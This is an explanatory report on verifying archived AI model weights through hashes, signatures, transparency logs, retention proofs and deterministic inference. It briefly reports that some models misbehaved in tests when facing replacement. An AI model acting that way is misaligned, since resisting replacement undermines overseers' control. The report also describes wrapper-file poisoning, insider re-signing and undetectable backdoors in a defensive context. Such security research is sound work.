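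The first version, from March 2026, describes a chain of signed records. The first record covers the training data and the next covers the weights. An optional record covers a quantized copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Another ties a deployment to the weights it runs, and the deployment then signs each answer it gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before, so an auditor can start from an answer and work back to the training data.

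This would help show whether the stored file is the one that users talked to, which an archive signature can't establish. A signed answer from 2026 would include the hash of the weights that the developer said were running. If a user kept that answer, a researcher in 2056 could compare its hash with the hash of the archived weights. The developer could still have lied about what it was running, but it would have had to do so at the time, in signed answers that many users held.

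The draft's weight hash covers only the tensors, though. It leaves out the tokenizer and chat template, which OMS includes if they are in the signed folder.

### The cost of hashing terabytes

All the data must be hashed each time a model is signed or verified. Each step of SHA-256 needs the result of the one before, so the work of hashing a single large file can't be split among many processors. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, can take up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. At four bytes per weight, this is about 250 megabytes per second, and the 2 TB example would take two and a quarter hours. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) report in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that a 100 GB model takes several minutes, which would mean an hour or more for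 2 TB.

Both papers move the work to GPUs, the chips that run large models, and use Merkle trees to divide it. Sentry cuts the model into 8,192-byte blocks and hashes each one in a separate thread, and a second program computes the root from the hashes. The 2 TB example would have about 244 million blocks, and a GPU can hash thousands of them at once.

In most settings, the fastest version of Sentry hashed models between 11 and 269 times faster than the processor did. The largest gain, for GPT2-XL with the SHA-3 hash function, would cut 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. The gains with SHA-256 were smaller, from 1.1 to 30 times across all versions, because modern processors have special instructions for that function. Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with a processor that hashed the whole model in one sequence, so a custodian who already hashes 400 shards in parallel would gain less.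 They also used a single GPU with 48 GB of memory, whereas the 2 TB example would need at least 42 of them just to hold the weights.

Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, state a hashing speed of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, so the 2 TB example would take under two seconds. They put GPU memory speed at a terabyte per second or more. At one terabyte per second, just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond, so a single GPU could reach the stated speed only if its memory were faster than that and hashing added almost nothing to the reading time.

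These methods don't make much difference to routine checks in an archive, because a hard drive delivers only about 250 megabytes per second, and even the slow processor in Gan and Ghodsi's example could keep up with that. The GPU methods are more useful when the model is revived. Normally a processor checks the file and the system then copies it to the GPUs, so an attacker who controls the machine has a chance to change the data in between. Hashing the weights once they are in GPU memory checks the copy that will actually run. Proof that nobody interfered with the check itself is further off, since Spoczynski and Melara's design for providing it relies on Intel hardware features that were not yet available.

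A custodian who wants to use such a check later would need to record more than the SHA-256 hash of a file now. The root of a Merkle tree over tensors in GPU memory is a different value, so the archive would need to include it too, along with the block size and the order of the tensors.

### What the signature must cover

Signing only the weights leaves much of a model's behaviour unprotected. Arif, Lou and Zheng showed this in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) with fifteen deployments of language and vision-language models, some open and some closed. They left the weights unchanged and modified only two accompanying text files. One was the wrapper, a script that arranges the user's request for the model and processes the answer before the user sees it. The other was a configuration file that the wrapper reads. Together, the modified files altered the model's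 answers after it had produced them, but the tampering was harder to notice by inspecting either file alone.

The changes in these tests were harmless, such as an added banner. Arif and colleagues built the altered deployments themselves, so their result shows what is possible but not how often it happens. They propose a small program that checks the wrapper while the system runs and records how it behaves. In storage, a signature can protect the same files. If the folder that the developer signs with OMS includes the wrapper and its configuration, changing either file after signing causes verification to fail. But if the signer planted the change before signing, the signature will be valid.

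A custodian who wants to be able to show that a revived model behaves as it used to should store the checkpoint in one folder with the wrapper, the standing instructions and the software that ran the model, and sign the whole folder.

The software around a model can also change while the model's files stay the same. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) describes a small tool that records a model's hash and the versions of the software packages in use when the model was saved, then checks both before the model is loaded again. After thirty years almost every package would differ, and staff could use the tool's report to see what to rebuild. The custodian has to archive the old packages separately, because the tool does not supply them.

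Finally, the developer needs to tie the signature to the right model. Suppose a developer signed the May and November versions of a model, and someone later puts the May files and their bundle in the November folder. The files match their manifest and the signature is genuine, so verification can succeed on the wrong model. A verifier could detect the swap by checking a signed register that lists each retired model's name beside the hash of its manifest.

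### Insiders who can sign

A valid signature shows only that the files are the ones the signer signed. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Liu and Tsai similarly point out that a dishonest company that quantizes other developers' models can validly sign a copy containing a backdoor.

The same applies to an insider at the custodian. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, who sabotaged its internal models. If such a person could also use the signing key, they could alter shard 217, make a new manifest and sign it, and every later verification would pass.

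CoSAI recommends signing a model at the end of training and again on publication, because a malicious insider could tamper with it in between. For an archive, the second signature would come when the model goes into storage. If the two manifests list different hashes for the same shard, someone must explain the difference.

They also recommend keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures internally and never releases the key. The OpenSSF tool has supported such devices since version 1.1.0, and Sharif's draft requires one for a provider's most important key. *AIBoMGen* (2026), which describes a prototype for signing records of training runs, suggests that each organisation could hold its own key this way. The device stops an insider from copying the key and using it after leaving the company, but an insider authorised to use the device can still sign a false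 manifest, because the device can't check whether a manifest is accurate.

In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the attackers inserted their code while the company was building its software, and the company's normal process then signed the result. CoSAI mistakenly cites the attack as a case of leaked signing keys. Thousands of customers installed the update, which carried a genuine signature, and keeping the signing key in hardware would not have prevented this.

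Requiring several signers deals with this better. The envelope format OMS uses can hold more than one signature, as Xygeni's *Attestation format* notes. Each signer could also make their own bundle, because OMS signatures are separate from the model. A custodian might require valid signatures from any two of three people, say the head of security, the head of research and an outside notary. An insider would then need an accomplice, and losing one key would not make the archive unverifiable. But the rule only helps if the signers compare the manifest with their own records before signing, because if the second signer approves whatever the first one sends, the company is still relying on one person.

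Sigstore presents its public log as a defence against a rogue insider who signs models in the company's name. If an insider altered a model first signed in 2026 and re-signed it through Sigstore in 2036, the log would show a new entry from 2036. The insider could not delete that entry, but somebody would have to notice it, and Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

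In the OpenSSF tool, signing with a hardware-held key and signing with a public log are separate methods. A signature made with a hardware-held key does not go into Sigstore's log automatically, so a custodian that wants both would have to publish the manifest's hash itself. The tool also allows a company to run a private copy of Sigstore, including the log. This keeps its signing activity confidential, but only the company's own staff can then check the log for suspicious entries, and the insider may be one of them.

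## The view that outsiders must be able to check

If the developer of the 2 TB model announces in 2056 that the revived file matches its reference hash, the match gives outsiders no reason to believe that the model is unchanged. The file and the hash both come from the developer's own systems, where an insider could have replaced both. A signature doesn't help if the developer controls the key, and neither does a log that only its staff can read.

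On this view, at least one copy of the reference hash must be kept where the custodian cannot rewrite it. Haber and Stornetta (1991) started from the same problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. Someone can edit a digital file without leaving a trace on the disk that holds it, whereas tampering with a sewn laboratory notebook leaves marks on the paper.

A custodian may also have reasons to mislead. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues note that a storage company might discard rarely used data to resell the space, or hide a loss to protect its reputation. The first motive is weak here because 2 TB costs little to keep. The second is more plausible, since a developer that had publicly promised to preserve a model and then lost a shard might be tempted to substitute one from a similar version.

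Some people want the promise to be checkable for the sake of AI systems too. Anthropic's first reason for preserving weights was that some models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and a promise can reassure a model only if the model believes it. The 2026 proposal "proof of retention" argues that credible promises are the basis for trust between developers and models, and that this trust makes bargaining possible. Its evidence is an impression from conversations in which models seemed more confident about claims with cryptographic backing. But a deployed model sees only what its operator gives it, so a dishonest company could fake the result of a check. A public record that many outsiders follow would be harder to fake because later models would read about it in many independent documents, although the company also chooses their training data.

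### Putting the hash beyond insiders' reach

The oldest method is to publish a hash in print. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, proposed combining the hashes of many documents into a Merkle tree each day and printing the root in newspaper advertisements, which libraries would keep on microfilm. Surety, a company, began using these ideas in 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with the current hash in the *New York Times*. An insider would have to alter the copies in many libraries to change such a record. The developer has to keep the short list of hashes that connects its model to the printed root.

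A trusted timestamp is quicker. The developer sends the hash to an outside service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The service never sees the model and doesn't need to store anything. But it could agree to sign a false date. Anyone who steals its key can also forge timestamps with earlier dates, as Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*.

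Haber and Stornetta defended against this by linking the timestamps. If the developer's hash is request 1,001, the certificate for request 1,002, which belongs to a different customer, includes that hash. Someone who doubts the date can ask that customer to produce the certificate, then ask the next customer, and so on. A service that wanted to backdate an altered model to 2026 would have to fit the model's hash between certificates it had already issued to other people, or create a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

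They also described a method with no central service, in which the witnesses are determined by the hash. A public formula turns the hash into a list of names from a directory, and each person on the list signs the hash and the time. A forger can't choose friendly witnesses, so they have to keep modifying the document until the formula produces a list of only accomplices. If one person in ten is corrupt and the list has 20 names, this takes about 10^20 attempts.

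Depositing the hash with other institutions needs no special technology. A notary, a university library and a rival developer could each file a copy. A rival is a good choice because it has little reason to help cover up a change. Two developers could hold each other's hashes. Institutions can close or lose records, so the developer should use several and publish the list.

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend together, so it is very hard for any one company to rewrite old entries. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields overlap, says an organisation can publish hashes of open-weight models on a blockchain so that users can tell whether their copy is unmodified. But the survey rejects the idea that this makes a model trustworthy, because a hash only identifies the model. Long-term checking also requires the ledger to survive. Ethereum,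 one of the largest blockchains, dates from 2015, and a researcher in 2056 would need both a copy of it and a reliable way to tell which entry the developer made.

### Inside a transparency log

The best-known transparency logs record the certificates that identify websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify how these logs work in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. The database that Google runs for the Go programming language is a closer parallel to a model archive. Valsorda explains in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that it records the name, version and hash of each software package, so that nobody can substitute a different package under the same name without leaving evidence.

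Consider a log with eight entries, each giving the name of a retired model and the hash of its manifest. H3 is the hash of entry 3, H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 joined together, and so on up to the root:

```
                        root
               /                   \
          H1234                     H5678
         /     \                   /     \
      H12       H34             H56       H78
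     /   \     /   \           /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4         H5   H6   H7   H8
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. If the 2 TB model is entry 3 and a researcher already has the root, the log's operator supplies the entry and three hashes, H4, H12 and H5678. The researcher then does the following:

1. Hash entry 3 to get H3.
2. Hash H3 with H4 to get H34.
3. Hash H12 with H34 to get H1234.
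4. Hash H1234 with H5678 and compare the result with the root.

Laurie and colleagues also have the log put one byte in front of an entry and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes. Otherwise, someone could pass off the hashes H1 and H2, joined together, as an entry.

A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Say the researcher saved the root when the log had six entries, so the root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The operator now supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The researcher hashes H1234 with H56 and checks that the result matches the old root. Then they hash H56 with H78 to get H5678, hash H1234 with H5678, and check that the result matches the new root. If the operator had rewritten entry 3 in the meantime, no single value of H1234 would fit both roots, unless the operator had found a collision in the hash function.

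Neither proof prevents an insider from later adding an entry for an altered checkpoint under the same model name. The researcher should therefore read every entry under that name and rely on the one made when the model was archived. A list of retired models would be easy to monitor because it might gain only a few dozen entries a year.

### Different histories for different people

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log. In one, entry 3 contains the original hash, and in the other it contains the hash of an altered model. The operator shows the first version to the public and the second to the researcher. Both have properly signed roots, and every proof the researcher requests will pass, because the second version is consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

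Independent witnesses remove most of the need for that trust. A witness is an outside organisation that remembers the last root it saw from a log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness the new root with a consistency proof, and the witness signs it only if the proof is valid. A witness needs to store only one root per log, so running one takes few resources. The researcher accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

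Valsorda's own log requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Two conflicting histories would then need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. In general, if the rule requires q of n witnesses, at least 2q − n of them would have to cheat. That is one witness under a two-of-three rule and three under a four-of-five rule, which still lets the log operate with one witness offline. Syta and colleagues wanted much larger groups. They calculate that with more than 3,000 participants, up to 1,000 could collude without being able to rewrite history. Their system, CoSi, collected signatures from 8,000 simulated witnesses in about two seconds and combined them into a single signature of about 100 bytes. A register of retired models would hardly need so many, but the result suggests that technology does not limit the number of witnesses.

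Witnessing is limited by how many organisations are willing to do it. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 witness devices held by custodians around the world, but all of them depend on the reputation of one team at Google, TrustFabric. In 2026 Transparency.dev was still preparing its production witness. IPng Networks promises in *Certificate Transparency* to support a testing witness until December 2029, which is short compared with a thirty-year archive. However, the researcher mainly needs the signatures that witnesses made around the time of archiving. If the developer and several outsiders save these with the witnesses' public keys, the entry can still be checked after a witness shuts down, although someone must renew old timestamps before the cryptography behind them weakens.

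Witnesses check only that the log is append-only and looks the same to everyone. They don't examine what the entries contain, so they would also sign a root that covers the hash of an empty file.

### What a published hash gives away

Publishing a hash reveals almost nothing about the weights themselves, because nobody knows how to reverse SHA-256 or can guess 2 TB of unpredictable numbers. But it lets anyone who already has a file confirm that it is the real model, so a thief could use the hash to convince a buyer that a stolen copy was genuine. If a developer published a hash for each dated version, outsiders could also see which releases had new weights and which only had a new name, though many users would welcome that.

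Small files are easier to guess from their hashes. Valsorda faced this problem with email addresses, since an attacker can hash millions of likely addresses and look for matches. A model's configuration file can be guessed the same way. If the file follows a known template and there are 200 plausible values for the number of layers, 500 for the width and 100 for another setting, there are only ten million possible files. An ordinary computer could hash them all in seconds and learn the architecture of a secret model. A developer should therefore not publish the whole manifest, which lists a separate hash for each file. The hash of the manifest is safe to publish, because the manifest includes the hashes of the weights, which nobody can guess.

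A salted commitment hides even more. The developer joins a long random number, the salt, to the manifest and publishes the hash of the two together. Without the salt, an outsider can't test a guess or authenticate a stolen copy. When the developer reveals the salt and manifest years later, anyone can check them against the published hash, and the developer can't substitute a different manifest without finding a hash collision.

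A salt is one more thing to preserve. If the company loses it, or an insider destroys it, nobody can check the commitment. A developer that wants to register each file separately, or is worried about buyers authenticating stolen weights, should use a salt and give copies to several trustees. In other cases, the plain hash of the manifest is simpler and leaves no salt to lose.

### Proving that the company still has the file

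A researcher who has the model can check it against a publicly recorded hash, but until then the hash does not show that the company still has the model. Asking the company to repeat the hash every year is pointless, because it could copy the hash from the public record. To prove that it still has the file, the company has to answer a question that it could not answer without it.

Two groups published methods for this in 2007, both with cloud storage in mind. In *PORs*, Juels and Kaliski defined a proof of retrievability, a short exchange that convinces a customer that a storage company can return a file in full. They begin with a simple version, in which the customer chooses a secret random key before handing over the file, hashes the key together with the file, and keeps the key and the hash. Later the customer reveals the key and asks the company for the hash. The company could not have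 computed the hash in advance, so a correct answer shows that it still has the file. Each key works only once, so the customer must store a key and hash for every future check. Juels and Kaliski's main objection is that the company must read the entire file each time.

Their own method avoids this with sentinels, which are random blocks that the customer hides throughout the encrypted file. They look the same as the encrypted data. For each check, the customer names the positions of some sentinels and asks for their values. A company that has deleted a fifth of the file will have lost about a fifth of the sentinels, so its chance of correctly returning 100 of them is about two in ten billion. The method typically makes the file about 15% larger, so the 2 TB example would become 2.3 TB.

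Their formal definition has two parameters, λ and ρ. Suppose a dishonest company sets up an archive. A scheme qualifies if the probability is at most ρ that this archive passes a check with probability λ or more but still has a non-negligible probability of failing to yield the file when the customer tries to extract it. The definition assumes that the archive treats checks and real requests alike. No proof of this kind can stop a company from passing every check and then refusing to hand over the file.

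*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) instead attaches a tag to each block. It uses RSA arithmetic, but a simpler version shows the idea. The customer chooses a secret multiplier, 7, and a secret number for each block, say 2 and 5. If the blocks are 3 and 4, their tags are 7 × 3 + 2 = 23 and 7 × 4 + 5 = 33. The company stores the blocks and the tags. To check them, the customer picks a random weight for each block, say 2 and 1. The company returns the weighted sum of the blocks, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and of the tags, 2 × 23 + 1 × 33 = 79. The customer multiplies the block sum by 7 and adds the weighted sum of the secret numbers, which gives 7 × 10 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 79, the same as the tag sum. If the company had lost the second block and guessed 5, the block sum would be 11 and the check would fail. In the main RSA version, the response is 148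 bytes however many blocks the customer asks about.

Both methods assume that the customer prepares the file and that the storage company does not know the secrets. A developer that archives its own model is both customer and storage company, so the methods suit it poorly. It could keep the sentinels it scattered and delete the model, or use the numbers 7, 2 and 5 to make a valid tag for any block, including a block of zeros. An outside auditor would have to prepare the file, with access to the weights, and keep the secrets from the developer.

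Outsiders can check a Merkle tree without any secrets, but the company would have to reveal parts of the weights at every check. Ateniese and colleagues describe a scheme that anyone can verify, but the company returns a weighted sum of blocks at each check, and an outsider with enough of these sums could solve for the model weights. One remedy is to encrypt the checkpoint first and prove possession of the encrypted file. The company must then also show that it still has the decryption key. Juels and Kaliski describe a scheme by Shah and colleagues that checks both the file and the key.

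### Why spot checks miss small edits

Sentinels, tags and Merkle trees all save effort by sampling. If x of a file's f blocks are bad, one random challenge misses them with probability 1 − x/f. The chance that c challenges find at least one bad block is therefore approximately

P = 1 − (1 − x/f)^c

If 1% of the blocks are bad, 459 challenges have a 99% chance of finding at least one, because the probability of missing them all is 0.99^459, or just under 1%. Ateniese and colleagues give almost the same number, 460, for a file of 10,000 blocks. The number hardly depends on the size of the file. For the 2 TB example in one-megabyte blocks, the company would read 459 megabytes in a few seconds, compared with over two hours for the whole model.

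This works well against a company that has thrown away a large part of the model, but badly against an insider who makes a small change. If one of the two million blocks is different, 459 challenges have about a 0.02% chance of finding it, and repeating them monthly for thirty years raises that to only about 8%. Even an insider who rewrote an entire tensor of 16,384 by 16,384 weights would change only about 537 blocks, and one round of 459 challenges would have a 12% chance of finding at least one of them.

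Error-correcting codes help recover lost data. In the simplest case, the customer stores the numbers 5 and 9 along with their sum, 14. If the 9 is lost, 14 − 5 restores it. *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) illustrates a stronger code that adds two check blocks to every four data blocks, so that any four of the six can rebuild the rest. The code can then repair small damage, and damage too large to repair is large enough for spot checks to find. An attacker must not know which blocks belong together, because destroying three of the same six would cause permanent loss that a spot check would probably miss. The customer therefore shuffles and encrypts the check blocks. Ateniese and colleagues calculate that, with reasonable settings, adding such a code lowers the guarantee's failure probability from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

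After a small edit, the original data can still be reconstructed from the check blocks, but the altered block stays in the file and the spot checks keep passing. Staff who load the data blocks without verifying each one will run the altered model. Only a hash of the whole file reliably detects a change this small.

For a model archive, the simple method that Juels and Kaliski set aside is therefore better. They objected to reading the whole file, which is a problem for a cloud company with millions of files, but a developer could easily read one model in full once a year. On the day of archiving, an auditor could prepare thirty yearly checks, each made up of a secret key and the hash that the key and the weights should produce. At 32 bytes for each key and each hash, the checks would take up 1,920 bytes. Each year the auditor would reveal one key, and the developer would have a day to return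 the matching hash. A change to a single bit of the weights would make the hash wrong, and the hash would not disclose the weights.

### "Proof of retention" and the file of zeros

The 2026 proposal applies these ideas to retired models. A developer would register a fingerprint of each model when archiving it, then regularly post a short proof that it still has the matching file. Anyone could check the proofs, and the file would never leave the developer. The author considers this safer than placing a copy with a third party, because it creates no new copies to steal. An unbroken series of proofs over the years would also become a reason for trust.

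The author estimates that storing a multi-terabyte model costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with redundancy, which is well under 0.1% of the cost of training it. That estimate leaves out the auditor's time, which could easily cost more. The author also calls the cryptography mature and off-the-shelf. That is fair for hashes and logs, but less so for proofs that anyone can check and that reveal nothing, since the developer must not control the secrets behind them.

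A more basic objection, which the paper acknowledges, is that a company could register a file of zeros, store it unchanged for thirty years, and pass every check. The proofs show only that the stored file matches the registered fingerprint. Separate evidence must show that the fingerprint belongs to the model that people used.

The author's main answer is an independent auditor, who would inspect the file at registration. A file of zeros would fail because it would not run as a language model. A careful auditor would hash the file, load the model from it, and compare the model's answers with those of the public service. Substituting a similar model, such as an earlier version, would be harder to catch. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a related trick, in which a company has one model certified and deploys another.

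An auditor can't confirm where a model's weights came from by training the model again. As *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) explains, training a large model twice on the same data gives different weights, and the methods that make training verifiable are practical for models with about a billion weights but still too expensive for frontier models. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model of the smaller size, whose training run ends in a single hash that outsiders can confirm by dividing the audit among themselves. Aguirre and Millet built a prototype that uses security chips to bind a model's weights to its training data and code, but it covers only fine-tuning, the additional training of an existing model. For frontier models, outsiders therefore have to trust someone about where the weights came from, though *Can Open Be Too Open?* notes that this need not be the developer. An auditor also can't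 certify that a model is free of backdoors, because there is no generally effective way to detect one introduced in training, even with access to the weights, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

A second answer is for the developer to publish the hash on the day it releases the model, perhaps as part of the model's public name. It then has less reason to lie, since it doesn't know which models it will later want to alter or lose. But outsiders must still trust the company that the hash is genuine unless someone tests it while the model is in service. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes such a test. The provider commits to its full-precision model at deployment and records some intermediate numbers for every answer, about a kilobyte per token. Auditors then choose answers at random and demand a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced them. A company that had committed to zeros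 would fail the first audit. Providers may delete the recorded numbers after a set time, so the audits must happen while the model is in use.

The copy that serves users may also differ from the one in the archive, because companies often quantize models to save money. Quantizing the archived weights again should in principle reproduce the served copy, but Liu and Tsai checked 198 popular quantized files and found that none came with enough information for an outsider to do this. A developer should also register the hash of the served copy and the exact settings and software that produced it.

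Hardware could provide a more direct link. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that AI chips could occasionally log a signed hash of the weights in their memory, and estimates that this is one to five years away. An auditor could compare these hashes with the archive if the developer recorded how it divided the model among the chips.

As a last resort, the author suggests giving the archived model prompts that people saved while it was in service and comparing its answers with the saved ones. This needs no preparation by the developer, but similar answers are weaker evidence than a matching hash.

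Models that developers have already retired can no longer be audited at release. If Anthropic registered a hash for Claude Opus 4 now, the hash would show only that the file had not changed since registration. Evidence for the period before that would have to come from saved conversations, so it matters that the developer registers the hash soon.

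## The view that the running model is what must be verified

On this view, the thing to verify is a retired model's behaviour, because the goal is a faithful revival, which means running the model so that it behaves as it did when in service. A researcher who confirms in 2056 that a file matches its published hash has not yet shown that the model behaves this way. The people who campaigned for GPT-4o missed the way it answered them, and anyone studying a retired model needs it to respond as it did in 2026. If models have preferences about retirement, which Anthropic treats as a possibility, those preferences might also be about running again, not just about a file surviving.

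*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) defines two services as equivalent only if, for every prompt, each possible answer has the same probability on both. A difference counts whether it comes from the weights, the software or the hardware, because a change in any of them can spoil an experiment or break an application.

Jason Clinton of Anthropic stated the opposite position clearly in April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. In a comment that Willison (2024) reproduces, he said that the model was a static file, that every server loaded it from "a frozen pristine copy" and ran the same software, and that Anthropic could see nowhere for drift to occur. Claude's answers did get worse sixteen months later, but the model was not the cause.

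### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. One sent requests to misconfigured servers, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. The third involved a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Parts of the calculation ran at different precisions, and the servers sometimes dropped the most probable next word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites the episode as a case of faulty serving that went undetected for weeks.

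A hash of the weights would have matched throughout the faults. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one of them also affected Opus 3, which the company retired about four months later. A conversation with Opus 3 saved in those weeks may therefore be a poor guide to how the model normally behaved. A custodian who wants reference outputs should record them deliberately, on a system known to work, and keep a list of the dates of known faults.

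Companies that serve the same published weights can also get different results. Karvonen and colleagues mention that Moonshot AI, which developed the open model Kimi K2, tested other companies' versions of it. Some versions were only 61 to 72% similar to the reference in how they called outside tools.

### Why the same weights give different outputs

Some of the variation is intentional. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the server always takes the most probable token. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

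The cause is rounding. Between 256 and 512, the bfloat16 format can represent only even whole numbers. Suppose a chip adds 256, 1 and 1. If it adds 256 and 1 first, the result of 257 rounds to 256, and adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If it adds 1 and 1 first, it gets 2, and 256 + 2 gives 258. Chips usually keep running totals at higher precision, which makes such differences much smaller but does not remove them.

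The order of addition depends on the kernel, a small program that carries out one step of the calculation on a GPU. To keep the whole chip busy, a kernel may add 1,000 numbers in one run or in four runs of 250, depending on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server handles together. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how a busy server groups a repeated request with different requests each time. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service.

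Hardware also affects a model's output, because different GPUs use different kernels, and dividing a model among more GPUs splits the sums differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can change a model's answers significantly. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, because a small difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

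Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which adds another source of variation. A router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can switch the token from one to the other, and the two may produce quite different numbers. Some systems also limit how many tokens an expert can process at once, so a token's route can depend on what other users have sent.

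### The Thinking Machines experiment

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, measured how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. The company gave an open model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

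Thinking Machines Lab showed that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gave exactly the same result every time, but changing the batch size changed the result. The unpredictable order in which a GPU's many cores finish, which engineers had often blamed, was therefore not the main cause of the variation. The company then wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order however many requests arrive together. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test on a smaller model, the better version of the new kernels increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on these kernels for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, by its developers.

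A custodian could use a deterministic inference mode for an exact test. On the day of archiving, staff would run a set of prompts, save the answers and hash them. A later run on the same kind of machine with the same software should reproduce every character. The mode is slower, but that would hardly matter for a few hundred prompts. Thinking Machines Lab warns that results can still differ between GPUs and between software versions, so the exact test depends on keeping the original set-up working.

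### What to archive besides the weights

Reviving a model faithfully requires everything that affected its answers in service. The evidence that each item matters comes mostly from services where it changed:

- The tokenizer and chat template. Chauvin and colleagues monitored one service where the probabilities stayed the same but the pieces of text attached to them changed, probably because of a new tokenizer. Karvonen and colleagues compared five companies that served the open model Llama 3.1 8B with their own reference copy. Two of them used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference.
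- The system prompt, or standing instructions. In 2025 there were three incidents in which xAI's Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt, two of which xAI blamed on rogue employees. Developers also revise these prompts legitimately, so an archive needs every version with its dates.
- The sampling settings, such as the temperature, limits on which tokens are eligible, and penalties for repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that one developer's own service applied a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens that had already appeared. Providers usually don't document such choices.
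- The inference code, which is the software that runs the model, with the compiler, its settings and all the packages they depend on. Anthropic's third bug arose at this level.
- A description of the hardware, including the type and number of chips, how the system divided the model among them, and the number format it used at each stage.

Chauvin and colleagues set a small example of good practice by publishing a list of the exact version of every Python package they used, a recipe for rebuilding the rest of the software, and the type of GPU. This information is enough for a few years, but a thirty-year archive also needs the packages themselves.

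### Old machines, emulation and porting

Even a complete software archive needs hardware to run on. The most direct solution is to keep the old machines, which can reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. In the 2 TB example, holding the weights alone would take at least 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, plus the equipment that connects them. Electronics fail in storage, and spare parts become unavailable. A large company could realistically keep such a cluster working for five or ten years, but keeping it working for thirty would require the kind of preservation work museums do.

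Emulation means writing a program that makes a new computer imitate the old one, so that the original software runs unmodified. If the emulator also reproduces the old chip's rounding, the outputs can be bit-identical. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the instructions GPUs use for matrix multiplication can each have their own internal order of addition, which an emulator would have to copy to reproduce the rounding. Chip makers do not usually publish these details, so staff would have to work them out by experiment while the hardware still exists. Emulation is also slow, which would be tolerable for checking a few hundred prompts but not for giving the public access to the model.

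Porting, or rewriting the inference code for new hardware, is the cheapest option and the one developers already use. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. But a port changes the order in which numbers are added, so its outputs will not exactly match the original's, and it can introduce bugs. Karvonen and colleagues ran one mixture-of-experts model in two standard programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's, with the same weights and settings. The Hugging Face version deviated from the reference about as much as a version that stored its working memory in 8-bit numbers. They concluded that users have to decide for themselves whether to accept a difference of that size.

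Porting is the most likely route for a thirty-year archive, and it is safer if the custodian keeps the old system running for a while after each move so that staff can compare it with the new one. They should also compare every port with the outputs recorded at the start, because small differences between successive ports could add up to a large change that no single old-to-new comparison would reveal. Archiving a short, readable version of the inference code would also help, even if it runs slowly, since a programmer in 2056 could port it more easily than code optimized for an obsolete chip.

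### Recording reference outputs

Saved answers make a weak reference because two runs of the same unaltered model can diverge at a single token. Once one run has produced "Queens" and the other "New York City", comparing the rest of the text word by word is of little use. Staff can avoid this problem by feeding the model a fixed text and recording the probability it gives to each likely next token at each position. Because the text is fixed, a small difference at one position does not change the input at the next.

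For the 2 TB example, a custodian could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 1,000 prompts in various languages and subjects, each with a fixed continuation of 500 tokens.
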